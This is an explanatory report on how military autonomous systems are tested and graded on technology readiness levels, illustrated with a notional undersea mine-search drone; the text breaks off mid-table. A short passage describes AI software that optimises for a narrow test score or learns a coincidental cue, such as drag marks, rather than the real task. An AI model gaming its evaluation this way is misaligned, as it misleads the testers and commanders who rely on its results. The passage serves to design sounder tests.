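# Developmental and Operational Testing of Military Autonomous Systems and Technology Readiness Levels

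## Autonomous systems, the two kinds of test and the nine readiness levels

A military autonomous system is a machine, such as a ground vehicle, aircraft, vessel or weapon, that receives a task and carries it out by sensing, deciding and acting without continuous human control. Armed forces test these machines in two ways. In developmental testing, engineers check during design whether a prototype does what they built it to do. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under conditions close to combat, and evaluators judge whether they can accomplish a mission with it. Officials also use test results to grade a technology on a nine-step scale, the technology readiness levels (TRLs), and to decide from that grade whether it is mature enough to go into a proposed weapon or vehicle. Most of the published material comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense now also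 calls itself the Department of War. Both names appear on documents in current use.

### Autonomy, artificial intelligence and automation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence (AI), a means the machine may use to carry out that task. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes problems when someone has to design a test.

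The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle that delivers cargo. The vehicle has to stay on the road, avoid holes and pedestrians, obey traffic signals, monitor its fuel and find its way. One component might interpret camera images using machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The route planner might use only hand-written rules. Other software might combine the interpreted images with the planned route to decide when to brake or steer. A vehicle that used only hand-written rules could still be autonomous if those rules let it do the job by itself.

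Simple automation falls below that threshold. The Department of Defense's guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules, automated functions on human-operated machines, and decision aids that never act physically. It would exclude cruise control in a truck with a driver, for example, and a program that only recommends routes on an officer's screen. How complex the rules must be is a matter of judgement.

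Autonomy also varies from task to task within one machine. The delivery vehicle might drive unaided on a clear road, then pull over when it detects a construction crew and signal a remote operator, who steers it through. Engineers say that a human is "in the loop" if the machine needs approval for its decisions, "on the loop" if a person watches and steps in when necessary, and "out of the loop" if the machine acts with no oversight. Testers of the delivery vehicle would have to examine its driving, the roadside stop and the handover to the operator. (Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves face extra reviews under a separate directive.)

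Testers judge an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as the share of pedestrians that the camera software detects. They judge the whole autonomous system by measures of effectiveness, such as whether the cargo arrives. A vehicle with excellent vision software can still fail to deliver its cargo. The department compares this approach to the way engineers test an aircraft's flight controls, first as a subsystem and then in flight.

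### Developmental and operational testing

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes developmental testing as work that contractors and the government share to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. The National Academies advise the US government on science, and their committee report *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) adds that testers start with components and subsystems, then test the integration of hardware and software, and finish with production qualification. At each stage they compare the results with technical specifications and the contract. Specialists do much of this work, and the Air Force trains pilots, navigators and engineers for flight tests at a dedicated school. Test conditions can be as artificial as the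 question requires, down to a single sensor on a laboratory bench. Engineers use the results to decide what to fix, and managers use them to judge whether the design is ready for the next stage.

Operational testing starts from the mission. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines it as testing by typical military users, in realistic combat conditions, of a system representative of what the forces will receive. An independent government agency runs the test and evaluates two main qualities. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, including against an enemy who jams, deceives and attacks, so evaluators judge the unit using the system. Operational suitability is the degree to which the forces can keep the system in use, taking into account reliability,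 maintenance, safety, transport, manpower and training. A delivery vehicle that met every specification could still rate poorly on suitability if, for example, it needed two engineers from the manufacturer to restart it after each stop.

Operational test results inform the decision whether to produce the system at full rate or deploy it. The government also conducts live-fire testing, in which testers attack a combat-ready system with realistic threats to learn how well it survives, or fire the weapon at realistic targets to learn how lethal it is.

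The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases, developmental and then operational. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to its engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee concluded that this arrangement had worked well for most weapons for 70 years but fails for AI and other software. Developers keep retraining an AI model as conditions change, so developmental testing has no natural end, and troops may later use a different version from the one they evaluated.

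Current Department of Defense policy already makes the division between developmental and operational testing less strict. Under integrated testing, operational evaluators may use data from contractor and developmental trials, as long as those trials still serve their original purpose. Dedicated operational tests are still required for anything the shared trials leave unresolved. Developmental and operational testing are probably best understood as two questions about a system, which testers may now investigate in the same month and sometimes on the same range.

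### Who does what

The contractor that develops the system usually tests it first. A programme office, the government team that buys the system, writes the master test plan, including its performance thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. The office may have its own developmental testers or review the contractor's data. According to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*, Congress's latest defence act adds a layer above these offices by establishing portfolio acquisition executives, who manage groups of programmes such as drone swarms.

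Each military service also has its own test organisations. The Air Force Test Center, which dates from 1951, handles developmental testing, and one of its wings operates about 90 aircraft and flies more than 1,900 test missions a year. For operational testing, each service has an independent agency that reports directly to the service's chief rather than to the programme office, which has a stake in a good result.

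Two Pentagon offices oversee the services' work. The developmental test office, called Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessments in the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategy for the largest programmes under developmental oversight. For the others, the Under Secretary analyses the data independently and advises the official who decides.

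The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has a stronger position, because Congress established the office by law. DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of every major programme, and it monitors the tests and reports on them independently. The office has shrunk since the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts in May 2025. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that it had removed all its public reports from its website.

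### The nine levels

Engineers at the American space agency NASA devised the first readiness levels in the 1970s, and the scale took formal shape in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). In a 1999 study of weapon programmes, auditors at GAO concluded that immature technology raised the risk of delays and cost overruns, and that maturing a technology before putting it into a product was perhaps the most important factor in the product's success. They recommended wider use of the levels, which the Pentagon endorsed in 2001, and it issued its first handbook in 2003. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) recounts this history. The department issued a further edition in February 2025.

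The table paraphrases the official descriptions by the Department of Defense.

| Level | What developers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed and reported the basic principles. |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, perhaps without proof. |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the critical functions, piece by piece. |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory, in rough form. |
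| 5 | More realistic components work together in a relevant environment. |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment. |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned design works in an operational environment. |
| 8 | The finished system works under expected conditions and passes its qualification tests. |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds under mission conditions. |

A relevant environment reproduces the most important and most demanding aspects of real use, and it can be a laboratory or a simulation. An operational environment has the conditions of actual use, or conditions very close to them, such as those on a test range. Between levels 6 and 7, testing moves from a relevant environment to an operational one, and developers need a prototype of the planned system because a representative model is no longer enough. Software has its own version of the table, with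 nearly the same headings but different details. At level 6, for example, developers must have partly integrated the software with existing systems and run it on realistic problems at full scale.

The official descriptions give developmental testing as an example at level 8 and operational testing as an example at level 9. Developmental testing also matters at the lower levels, because engineers test throughout development and those levels depend on the results. A system can reach level 9 by succeeding in an operational test, without being used in war.

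### From prototype to fielding

A major American weapon programme passes through three formal decisions, Milestones A, B and C. After Milestone A, developers mature the technologies and build early prototypes. Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, the expensive phase in which the contractor designs the complete system in detail. Milestone C starts limited production, and by then the Department of Defense expects critical technologies to have reached level 7. Troops traditionally run the main operational test on the first production units. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* places the decision on full-rate production next, followed by deployment.

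Fielding also happens in stages. The service declares initial operational capability once an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and full operational capability once the system can perform all its intended missions, which may be several years later.

Before Milestone B, a prototype mostly helps to show that a technology is feasible. Later prototypes are closer to the system that the contractor intends to produce. The department's definition of a prototype includes virtual models, so a "prototype demonstration" may involve no physical vehicle.

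Readiness levels have had legal weight at Milestone B. Until December 2024, the official in charge had to certify that the programme's technology had worked in a "relevant environment", the scale's phrase for levels 5 and 6. Congress then replaced "certification required" with "factors to be considered" in the provision's title, according to the U.S. Code. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the current text, which lists the demonstration among fourteen factors that the official must confirm having considered. On a plain reading, the official could now approve the programme even after finding the demonstration inadequate.

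The wait after such a decision can be long. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Urgent needs, rapid prototyping and software have faster routes, each with its own decision points instead of the milestones.

### The rules in 2026

Two instructions govern American military testing. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) once covered both developmental and operational testing, but the December 2024 instruction replaced it for operational and live-fire testing. *DoDI 5000.89* remains the basis for developmental testing, and the Department of War cited it as authority for its manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (February 2026). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no successor to either instruction as of its latest entry, from April 2026, although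 the Pentagon replaced its process for setting military requirements that January. Further revisions are likely because the Secretary ordered the department in November 2025 to streamline test requirements and reduce oversight of testing.

These instructions bind programmes. The guidebooks on autonomy and on readiness assessment are advice, and a programme may decline to follow them.

Allied governments share some of these aims. Fifty-eight states, including Britain and Australia, have endorsed a 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and for a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration sets norms but leaves each state to organise its own testing, so a state that endorses it may have no equivalent of Milestone B or DOT&E.

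### One system's results and a technology's level

A test result describes one machine, running one version of its software, on particular ground, in particular weather, with particular people nearby. Reviewers assign a readiness level to each critical technology rather than to the system as a whole. A critical technology is a new or newly applied technology on which the system depends and which could make its development fail. The Department of Defense warns that the levels "are not a measure of design validity". They indicate how ready a technology is to go into a larger system, which nobody has built yet at Milestone B.

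Suppose the delivery vehicle completes 40 runs on a dry desert range. Reviewers might accept the runs as a demonstration in a relevant environment and rate its camera-based road-following at level 6. Another programme office might then cite that rating to support an armoured carrier that the army wants for winter use in northern Europe. The carrier is heavier and its cameras are mounted higher, and nobody has tested it or run the software in snow. The office would be assuming that 40 desert runs represent all conditions of use, that one vehicle's results apply to the technology in general, and that the technology will work on a different vehicle.

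Such reasoning is often sound for an engine or a gearbox, because engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate the effect of a new vehicle or climate. They can calculate much less about perception software. The National Academies committee thought it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Whether the desert runs support any claim about the carrier depends first on the original vehicle's task and on how precisely someone had written down the criteria for success.

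## Turning an assigned task into measurable test criteria

An officer can tell an experienced minehunting crew to "search this area for mines" and expect sensible results, because the crew knows roughly how thorough to be, what to do about a doubtful object and when to return. A test team cannot score a machine against that instruction. It doesn't specify what counts as finding a mine, how many mines the machine may miss, how often it may mistake a rock for one, or what seabed and weather conditions it must handle, so two testers could watch the same search and disagree about whether it succeeded.

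Someone has to write down the task, the conditions under which the system must perform it and the standard it must reach. Armed forces already do this for people. Under the U.S. Navy's *Universal Naval Task List* (2008), a catalogue of the jobs that naval units perform, a commander sets a standard by choosing a measure, such as "share of mines found", and assigning it a criterion, such as "at least 90%". One measure is sometimes enough, but a task such as engaging targets may need one for time and another for accuracy.

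The catalogue also helps define where a task ends. The navy lists mine hunting, minesweeping and mine neutralisation separately, and under hunting it has further entries for finding a suspicious object again and for identifying it. A machine that only searches for mines should not fail its test for leaving them in place.

### A notional mine-search drone

Suppose a navy wants an undersea drone that scans the seabed with sonar, which forms images from reflected sound, and reports the position of everything it classifies as a mine. Navies use similar machines. According to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Looks to Fleet-wide Expeditionary Mine Warfare* (2026), American sailors planned to train off San Diego in June 2026 with two Mark 18 Mod 2 Kingfish, undersea vehicles that typically use sonar to locate and map possible mines.

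The notional drone must find at least 90% of the mines in its assigned area, raise at most one false alarm per square nautical mile, stay inside its boundary and return unaided. If the area covers 10 square nautical miles (about 34 square kilometres) and testers lay 20 dummy mines in it, the drone must find at least 18 and raise no more than 10 false alarms. This example shows how the scoring works, but 20 mines are too few to establish a 90% rate with much confidence.

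The drone has to meet all four criteria on the same mission, since each is easy to meet alone. For example, a drone could avoid false alarms by reporting nothing, or stay within its boundary by never leaving the dock.

Testers also need rules for scoring a report. They might count a mine as found if the reported position is within 20 metres of the true one, and count two reports of the same mine as one find. To apply these rules, they need an accurate record of where everything was, which they call ground truth. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, warned that testers often fail to record ground truth well enough, particularly in operational tests that last for days. Currents can shift or bury a dummy mine on the seabed, so testers would have to survey the positions again after the search.

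### Why requirements for autonomy go wrong

Engineers can usually write workable requirements for a drone's hull, battery or radio, but its behaviour is much harder to specify. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a team of systems engineers with no expertise in autonomy trying to write a requirement for a robot arm that has to pick up a tool while avoiding other objects in its workspace.

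The team may specify so much detail that the autonomy designer has nothing left to design, and the details may contradict each other. "The arm shall not contact objects" rules out "the arm shall grasp the tool", because a tool is an object. If the engineers list the objects to avoid, they create a loophole, since nobody can list everything that might turn up in the workspace. Alternatively, the team may reject behaviours as untestable or not specific enough until only a very general statement is left. The designer then has to guess what the customer wanted.

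These mistakes are hard to avoid because the writers cannot foresee every situation the machine will meet, and a behaviour that is right in one situation may be wrong in another. They are also used to writing for people, who fill in unstated assumptions without noticing.

The drone's criteria conflict in the same way. If the recovery ship waits outside the search area, the drone cannot both stay inside its boundary and return to the ship. A human pilot would realise that the boundary was not meant to apply to the trip home, but for the drone, someone has to define a transit corridor and include it in the permitted area.

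A requirement that the drone "search effectively in all conditions" would be too broad to test. Requiring it to search in parallel lanes 50 metres apart would probably be too narrow, since that would rule out a better pattern only because crewed ships search that way. The Department of Defense advises writers to state what the system should do, and to specify the method only if the method itself matters. The search pattern might matter if nearby divers needed to predict the drone's route. Writers should also ask for the minimum capability the mission needs and record the constraints they have assumed.

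A clear requirement can still be impractical to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that small changes in conditions can cause large changes in an AI component's results, so testers may need many trials to characterise it. They therefore have to check that the programme can afford the tests a requirement implies. The guidebook also treats the use of AI as a design choice that should be left out of a statement of required capability. The drone's requirement should concern the mines it finds, regardless of the software used to recognise them.

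### From the mission to its functions

With the mission criteria in place, engineers can work backwards to the functions that the drone needs. The Department of Defense wants autonomy requirements to define which decisions the machine must make, what information it needs to make them, how to tell a good decision from a bad one, and the conditions in which it will make them. The drone must decide, for example, whether to turn back for a second look at a doubtful object. For that it needs the object's position, the quality of the first image and its remaining battery charge. A good decision would make the report more accurate without using energy needed for the rest of the search.

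Engineers commonly sort such functions with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making that the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised. A machine observes by turning sensor signals into data. It orients itself by interpreting the data using its stored picture of the world and its mission settings. It then decides what to do and acts, and the results change what it observes next. Testers can examine orienting and deciding in simulation because both happen entirely in software, whereas observing and acting involve the physical world.

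The table gives each of the drone's functions a measure of performance. The thresholds are invented.

| Function | What the drone does | Measure of performance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Scans the seabed with sonar | Share of seabed along its route that it images clearly | 95% |
| Orient | Interprets the images | Share of clearly imaged mines that it recognises | 95% |
| Orient | Interprets the images | Share of mine-like rocks that it correctly dismisses | 95% |
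| Decide | Plans its route, its second looks and its return | Share of simulated missions in which it covers the area and keeps enough charge to get home | 99% |
| Act | Steers, and records what it has found | Share of recognised mines that it reports within 20 metres of their true position | 95% |

These component measures are separate from the drone's measure of effectiveness, which is the share of mines it finds on a mission. If it found only 14 of the 20 mines, engineers would know that something was wrong and could use the component measures to help find the cause.

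Decisions are the hardest of these functions to measure. A mission can fail after a good decision because the machine carried it out badly, and an early decision can restrict every later one. Porter and colleagues recommend recording intermediate progress as well as the final outcome, comparing this to American football, where it is easier to judge a play by the yards it gained than by who won the game. For the drone, testers could record every hour how much seabed it had searched and how much charge it had left. A drone that had used half its battery on a quarter of the area would be on course to run out of charge before finishing, even if it had found every mine so far.

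### The conditions under which the claim must hold

A drone that finds 90% of mines on flat sand may find far fewer among boulders. According to a 2001 National Academies report on naval mining, the conditions that matter include tides and currents, which can hamper remote vehicles and help bury mines, and the number of objects on the seabed that look like mines. Too many such objects make hunting with sonar very slow. The effect depends heavily on the particular sonar, including its resolution and signal processing, so results from one sonar may be a poor guide to another.

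Naval planners word each condition to complete the phrase "perform this task under conditions of" and quantify it where possible. The drone's four criteria would apply only under its listed conditions, which might be water 10 to 50 metres deep, a bottom of sand or firm mud, currents of up to one knot, mines lying on the seabed rather than under it, and no more than 15 mine-like rocks per square nautical mile.

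The limit on rocks is needed because the number of false alarms depends on the number of rocks as well as on the software. Software that correctly dismisses 95% of mine-like rocks will report the other 5% as mines. With 15 rocks per square nautical mile, that makes 0.75 false alarms, which is within the limit of one. With 40 rocks it makes two, so the drone fails even though its software performed equally well.

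The proportion of routes that are mined also affects how often an alarm is right. Porter and colleagues describe a machine that travels ahead of troops and declares whether a route is mined. Testers try it on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones, and it correctly classifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 97%. But if only one route in a hundred is really mined, then among 10,000 routes the machine would raise correct alarms on 99 of the 100 mined routes and false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 clear ones. An alarm would then be right only 17% of the time. If one route in ten were mined, the figure would be 69%. Testers can still use equal numbers of mined and clear routes, which is often efficient, but they have to correct for the true proportions before telling a commander how far to trust an alarm.

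Someone also has to decide how much of this to tell the developer. Modern AI developers are very good at optimising for a number, and the system that scores best may not do the job best. If the drone's developer knew that every dummy mine would be a steel cylinder on clean sand, the software could become excellent at that narrow task. Porter and colleagues recommend using several measures for each aspect of performance, varying the test sites, judging the mission as a whole, and keeping the exact scoring criteria and test locations from the developer. Secret criteria are hard to reconcile with the usual advice to make requirements explicit, and a company can hardly sign a contract to meet a threshold it has never seen. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the drone's four criteria and its conditions but withhold the test site, the layout of the mines and some of the secondary measures.

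### Stating what the drone must not do

A drone could find every mine and still behave unacceptably. It could bump into a mine, surface in front of a ferry, or mark a stretch of seabed as searched when its sonar had produced only noise. A ship's captain might then rely on that false record. The requirement should explicitly rule out such behaviour because the search criteria do not cover it.

One of the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI is that systems should be "governable", meaning that they can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can switch them off if they misbehave. According to the department's AI guidebook, quantifiable measures for these principles are not well established. Testers have to turn each principle into events they can observe. For the drone, one rule might be that it must stop searching and head for its recovery point if its estimated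 position could be wrong by more than 50 metres.

Prohibitions are harder to test than required tasks. One successful search shows that the drone can search, but it could stay inside its boundary for any number of missions and still cross it on a later one. Testers learn more by trying to make it cross. They might send the drone along the edge of its area with a current pushing it outwards, or feed it a false position, and record how far it strays.

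Testers also need their own way of tracking the drone. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so a submerged drone typically estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows with time. Its log could show a course entirely inside the boundary when the drone was actually 200 metres outside.

### Passing every component test and failing the mission

Suppose the drone meets every threshold in the table. It images 95% of the seabed along its route clearly, recognises 95% of the mines in those images, and reports 95% of the recognised mines within 20 metres of their true position. Each figure is comfortably above 90%. But a mine has to get through all three stages before it counts as found. If the mines are spread evenly over the area, the expected share is

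0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or about 17 mines out of 20. The drone needs 18. To average 90% over the whole chain, each of the three stages would have to reach almost 97%. An engineer can catch this kind of failure on paper, provided that someone thinks to multiply the numbers before writing them into a contract.

The Department of Defense warns that integrated systems can fail even when every component is "fully functioning", partly because engineers often test components with ideal inputs. A small fault in one stage can grow as it passes through later stages.

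This could happen to the drone even with every condition inside its stated limits. A steady current of just under one knot flows across its path, so it has to point slightly into the current to stay on course. The drone passed its steering test because that test measured only its distance from the planned line. But the sonar now scans the seabed at an angle, which slightly smears the images. The recognition software, which engineers had tested on sharp images, then marks 60 rocks as doubtful.

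The planner sends the drone back to look at each doubtful object again, which is sensible. Each second look takes five minutes, and together they take five of the drone's 20 search hours. The simulated missions had included only a handful of doubtful objects. With its battery running low, the drone correctly returns home, leaving a quarter of the area unsearched. It has stayed inside its boundary, raised few false alarms and returned unaided. Yet even if it found every mine in the part it searched, it would have found only about 15 of the 20 mines.

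Nobody could trace that failure to a broken part. The engineers might fix it by correcting the images for the angle, limiting the number of second looks, or fitting a bigger battery. They would then have to test the whole drone again to see whether the change worked.

Even the four mission criteria only approximate what the navy wants, which is presumably to get ships through safely. A drone that found 18 of 20 mines would pass, although the two it missed might lie in the only channel deep enough for the ships. One that found 17 but finished in half the time might be more useful to a commander in a hurry, because it could search the area twice in the same time. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook allows better performance than required on one measure to make up for a shortfall on another, if testers have characterised the system well enough to show that the mission would still succeed.

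### Using human performance as the standard

For many tasks, the obvious source for a figure like 90% is the standard set for the people who do the job now. The Department of Defense suggests starting from existing training and proficiency standards, which users already understand. A navy that certifies sonar operators by testing them on recorded images could give the drone's software the same test.

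The Department of Defense's AI guidebook notes that the requirement "detects targets as well as humans" does not specify whether the machine must match the best human or the average one, or that person's peak or typical performance. An operator who spots 95% of mines in the first hour of a watch may spot far fewer in the sixth. Human results vary especially widely on the sort of tasks people want to give to AI. It would be better to test a group of qualified operators on the same images under realistic conditions, choose a point in their range of scores, and write that number into the requirement.

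Some tasks have no human standard, or have one that depends on an instructor's judgement. A machine may also work so differently from a person that comparing the two means little, as when it searches 34 square kilometres of seabed in a day, which no diver can do.

Tests designed for people also leave out a great deal that examiners can take for granted. Porter and colleagues give the example of a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test. The examiner only needs to check eyesight briefly and watch some manoeuvres, because sixteen years of life have already shown that the candidate can see, can control their limbs and wants to stay alive. Testers cannot assume any of this about a driverless car. They recommend human certification as the starting point for testing a machine, followed by a search for everything that examiners assume about human candidates. The drone's testers have to check whether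 it reports a patch of seabed as clear without having looked at it, which an examiner of sonar operators would never think to check.

### Certifying one task at a time

Under task-based certification, a navy can approve the drone for one task at a time. Evaluators assess whether it can perform a particular mission-essential task in its intended environment, and they approve it for further tasks as it improves, much as a pilot earns additional ratings. The drone might first earn approval to search sandy seabeds with an operator reviewing its images, later to search them without review, and then to search among rocks. Evaluators would withhold approval for any task on which the evidence was insufficient.

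This method suits autonomous systems better than a long checklist of separate requirements, since the drone in the crosscurrent would have passed the checklist. It is also expensive, because evaluators need realistic scenarios and suitable measures for every task. They still have to use judgement when a task involves complex decisions. The Department of Defense notes that the method assumes a system will keep improving, which some systems don't need to do. The method's advice to break complex tasks into smaller ones is also risky, because separate certificates for navigating, recognising mines and managing the battery would bring back the checklist's problem. Evaluators therefore have to test the combined task as well.

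For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly, Porter and colleagues propose a version modelled on the training of hospital doctors. Developers train the system in all its skills, but the armed forces at first field only the least risky one, under supervision. While the system does that job, it also records what it would have done with wider permission, and evaluators use the record to decide whether to extend its approval. The drone could officially search sand and, when it passed over rocks, log its findings there without anyone relying on them. To check those findings, the navy would still have to send divers or another vehicle, including to a sample of the places where the drone had reported nothing.

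## How developmental testing moves from simulation to live trials

The mine-search drone goes through many cheaper tests before a navy risks it on a real search. A day at sea with a support ship, dummy mines and a survey team produces one search in one set of conditions. A computer can run a thousand simulated searches in a day, but every simulated seabed leaves something out. The Department of Defense treats this as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods that cover many situations have to simplify them, and the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover more than a few.

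Testers usually start by testing one component on a computer and work up to testing the whole drone in the water. They use the early results to choose the conditions for the expensive sea trials. They would learn little from a sea trial in conditions where the drone is already known to fail or to succeed easily, so they concentrate on the conditions in between.

### Tests on a computer and on the bench

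The image-recognition software can go first, since it doesn't need a drone. Testers give it sonar images whose contents they already know. They measure the share of mines it recognises, the share of its alarms that are right and the time it takes per image. The images must differ from those the developers used to train and adjust the software, or it could score well on remembered examples. (Operational testers later bring independent data of their own.)

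If the software recognises 97% of mines on sand but only 80% on gravel, for example, the next round of tests should include plenty of gravel. But a fixed set of stored images can't reproduce a mission, where each turn the drone makes changes the next image.

Software can also score well for the wrong reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a study of software that helps aircraft land by camera, points out that test data alone cannot readily show whether a model has learned something general or relies on a coincidence. For example, if a boat had dragged every dummy mine into place, the drone's software might have learned to find drag marks rather than mines.

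Next, engineers join the recognition software to the software that plans and steers, and run the combined system in a simulated sea. They need a model of the drone and its sensors, a model of the water and seabed, and a set of scenarios. Algorithms can generate the scenarios by randomly varying the currents, terrain and sensor noise, but an expert has to set the ranges to keep the scenarios plausible. The Department of Defense prefers to run the exact software that will go into the drone, which may mean negotiating access to the contractor's code. It also prefers a government-owned simulator, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals.

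A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time finishes the drone's 20-hour search in 72 seconds, though some decision software works properly only at normal speed and would need the full 20 hours. Testers record how many mines the drone found, how much charge it had left and where each failed mission went wrong. They use these records to map the conditions in which the drone succeeds or fails. The map omits any effect that nobody thought to model, and engineers call the resulting difference between simulation and real life the reality gap.

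Up to this point, the software has run on whatever computers the developers had. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the drone's own computer on a bench and feed it simulated sensor signals in real time, mainly to find out whether it makes decisions quickly enough. Software that interprets an image in 0.2 seconds on a desktop machine might take two seconds on the drone's small processor. A drone moving at two metres per second would then travel four metres before it could react, instead of 40 centimetres.

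Engineers can also use the bench to cut off a sensor, fill the memory or delay a message, and check that the drone fails safely. They then add the delays they measured to the simulation and install the corrected software in a vehicle. They still don't know how a real sonar behaves in moving salt water, because a model produced all the signals in the bench tests.

### Tests with real vehicles

If the intended drone does not exist yet or is too valuable to risk on new software, testers can install the software in a surrogate platform, a proven vehicle that stands in for the drone. For aircraft, the Department of Defense suggests moving from simulated physics to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the intended aircraft. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply real flight data. Common software interfaces make each move easier.

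The drone's developers might test its software on a surrogate, such as an undersea vehicle that the navy has owned for years. Its crew already knows how it handles, so if it suddenly swerves, the new software is probably the cause. Testers can take the same measurements as in simulation, this time with real sonar and currents, and use the data to correct their models. But they can learn little about a drone that needs 30 metres to turn from a surrogate that needs five. A small surrogate may also be unable to carry the intended computer, and tests on a simplified one can miss faults that arise only when all the parts of the full system interact.

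Some situations are too dangerous, crowded or expensive to stage in full. Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes real equipment ("live") with people operating simulators ("virtual") and simulated people operating simulated equipment ("constructive"). The drone might search a real bay while a computer adds simulated mines to its sonar data. A sailor in a simulator could steer a ship towards it, and a program could add twenty fishing boats. Testers would check whether the drone avoided the traffic and whether its operator noticed its request for help in time. They can begin with mostly simulated elements and replace them with real ones as the system matures.

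A test that mixes live and simulated elements works only if they all use consistent time and position data. Simulation programs differ in how they represent rotation, so a vehicle that tilts left in one could appear to tilt right in another. A simulated ship also makes no wake in the real water, and a simulated mine doesn't disturb the real sand around it. Testers can reuse the scenarios and safety procedures in fully live trials, but they have to measure these missing physical effects there.

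Finally, the intended drone searches for physical dummy mines on a closed range, where the test team controls what it encounters. It makes sense to begin in calm water over sand and add currents and rocks later. The team measures how well the drone performs each function and the whole mission, and checks the drone's log against independent tracking. It has to work out statistically how many runs it needs. These trials produce a list of faults to fix before operational testing and the best data for correcting the simulation. They can't show how ordinary sailors would use the drone or how an enemy would respond to it.

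### When the simulation and the sea disagree

Before relying on a simulation, engineers verify it by checking that they programmed the model correctly, and validate it by comparing its predictions with real measurements. An official may then accredit it, which means formally accepting it for a stated use. Accreditation for one use shouldn't carry over to another. For example, a mine-hunting drone's simulator might be good enough for comparing search patterns on flat sand but not for predicting how many mines the drone will find among rocks.

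To validate the simulator, testers run the same missions in simulation and at sea. The Department of Defense wants them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the drone finds 90% of the mines on average in both cases, but its results range from 88% to 92% in simulation and from 70% to 100% at sea. A commander who relied on the simulator would expect every search to find about 90% of the mines, when some could find only 70%.

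When the simulation and the sea trial disagree, the simulation usually rests on a faulty assumption or model. For example, the simulator might predict that the software will recognise 94% of mines in the steady current that forced the drone to point slightly sideways and smeared its images, but in the sea trial the software recognises 78%. The engineers find that the simulated sonar always faced straight along the drone's path. They correct the model and repeat the earlier simulations that depended on it. They should also check the sea trial itself, since the dummy mines may have moved after the survey.

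Predicting the result of a new sea trial before running it is a better test of the simulator than adjusting it until it reproduces the 78%. Testers should probably also take the drone to sea in a few conditions that look easy in simulation. If they rely on the simulator to choose their live trials, they won't discover its errors about those conditions.

### A fixed sequence or a continuous process

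The Department of Defense now wants testing to run continuously from the first experiments until after fielding, rather than in the traditional separate stages. Testers run a large batch of simulations, check selected results with a few accurate tests, correct the models and repeat. In each cycle they add components or harder conditions. For example, a drone could be searching sandy seabed at sea while testers still use simulations to study how it performs among rocks.

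The difference matters most when the software changes. If the developers retrained the recognition software after a sea trial, they would go back a stage in a fixed sequence. In a continuous process, they could rerun the stored images and an overnight batch of simulations, recheck the timing on the bench and return to sea within a week or so. If the developers have isolated the safety-critical code from the rest, a new map display for the operator needs much less testing than a new steering program.

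Continuous testing follows much the same order, but the team goes through it many times. Software updates may come weekly or even daily, and the department acknowledges a conflict between testing quickly and testing well. Contracts and policy don't always support continuous testing, and the department concedes that it may be optimistic to expect company tests, government tests and operator training to merge efficiently. Someone must also track which software version produced each result.

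### Looking for failures on purpose

Random scenarios can miss the conditions that matter most. In boundary testing, a program searches the simulation results for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. It might find that the drone recognises 93% of mines in a current of 0.6 knots but only 70% at 0.8 knots. The next sea trial should cover that range of currents. The simulation must be reasonably accurate, or the search will find the wrong boundary.

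In adversarial testing, people or software play the enemy. They might scatter decoys that resemble mines, make noise to confuse the sonar or send false commands. They adapt their attacks as they learn how the drone responds. However, a real enemy may use tactics the testers did not try, and repeated attacks can wear out the test vehicles.

Analysts use hazard analysis to find dangers before anyone switches the machine on. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a control problem, so it can reveal accidents in which no part breaks. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. For each command, they identify how it could be unsafe and then what might cause that. The table applies the four types of unsafe command to the drone's command to surface.

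| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
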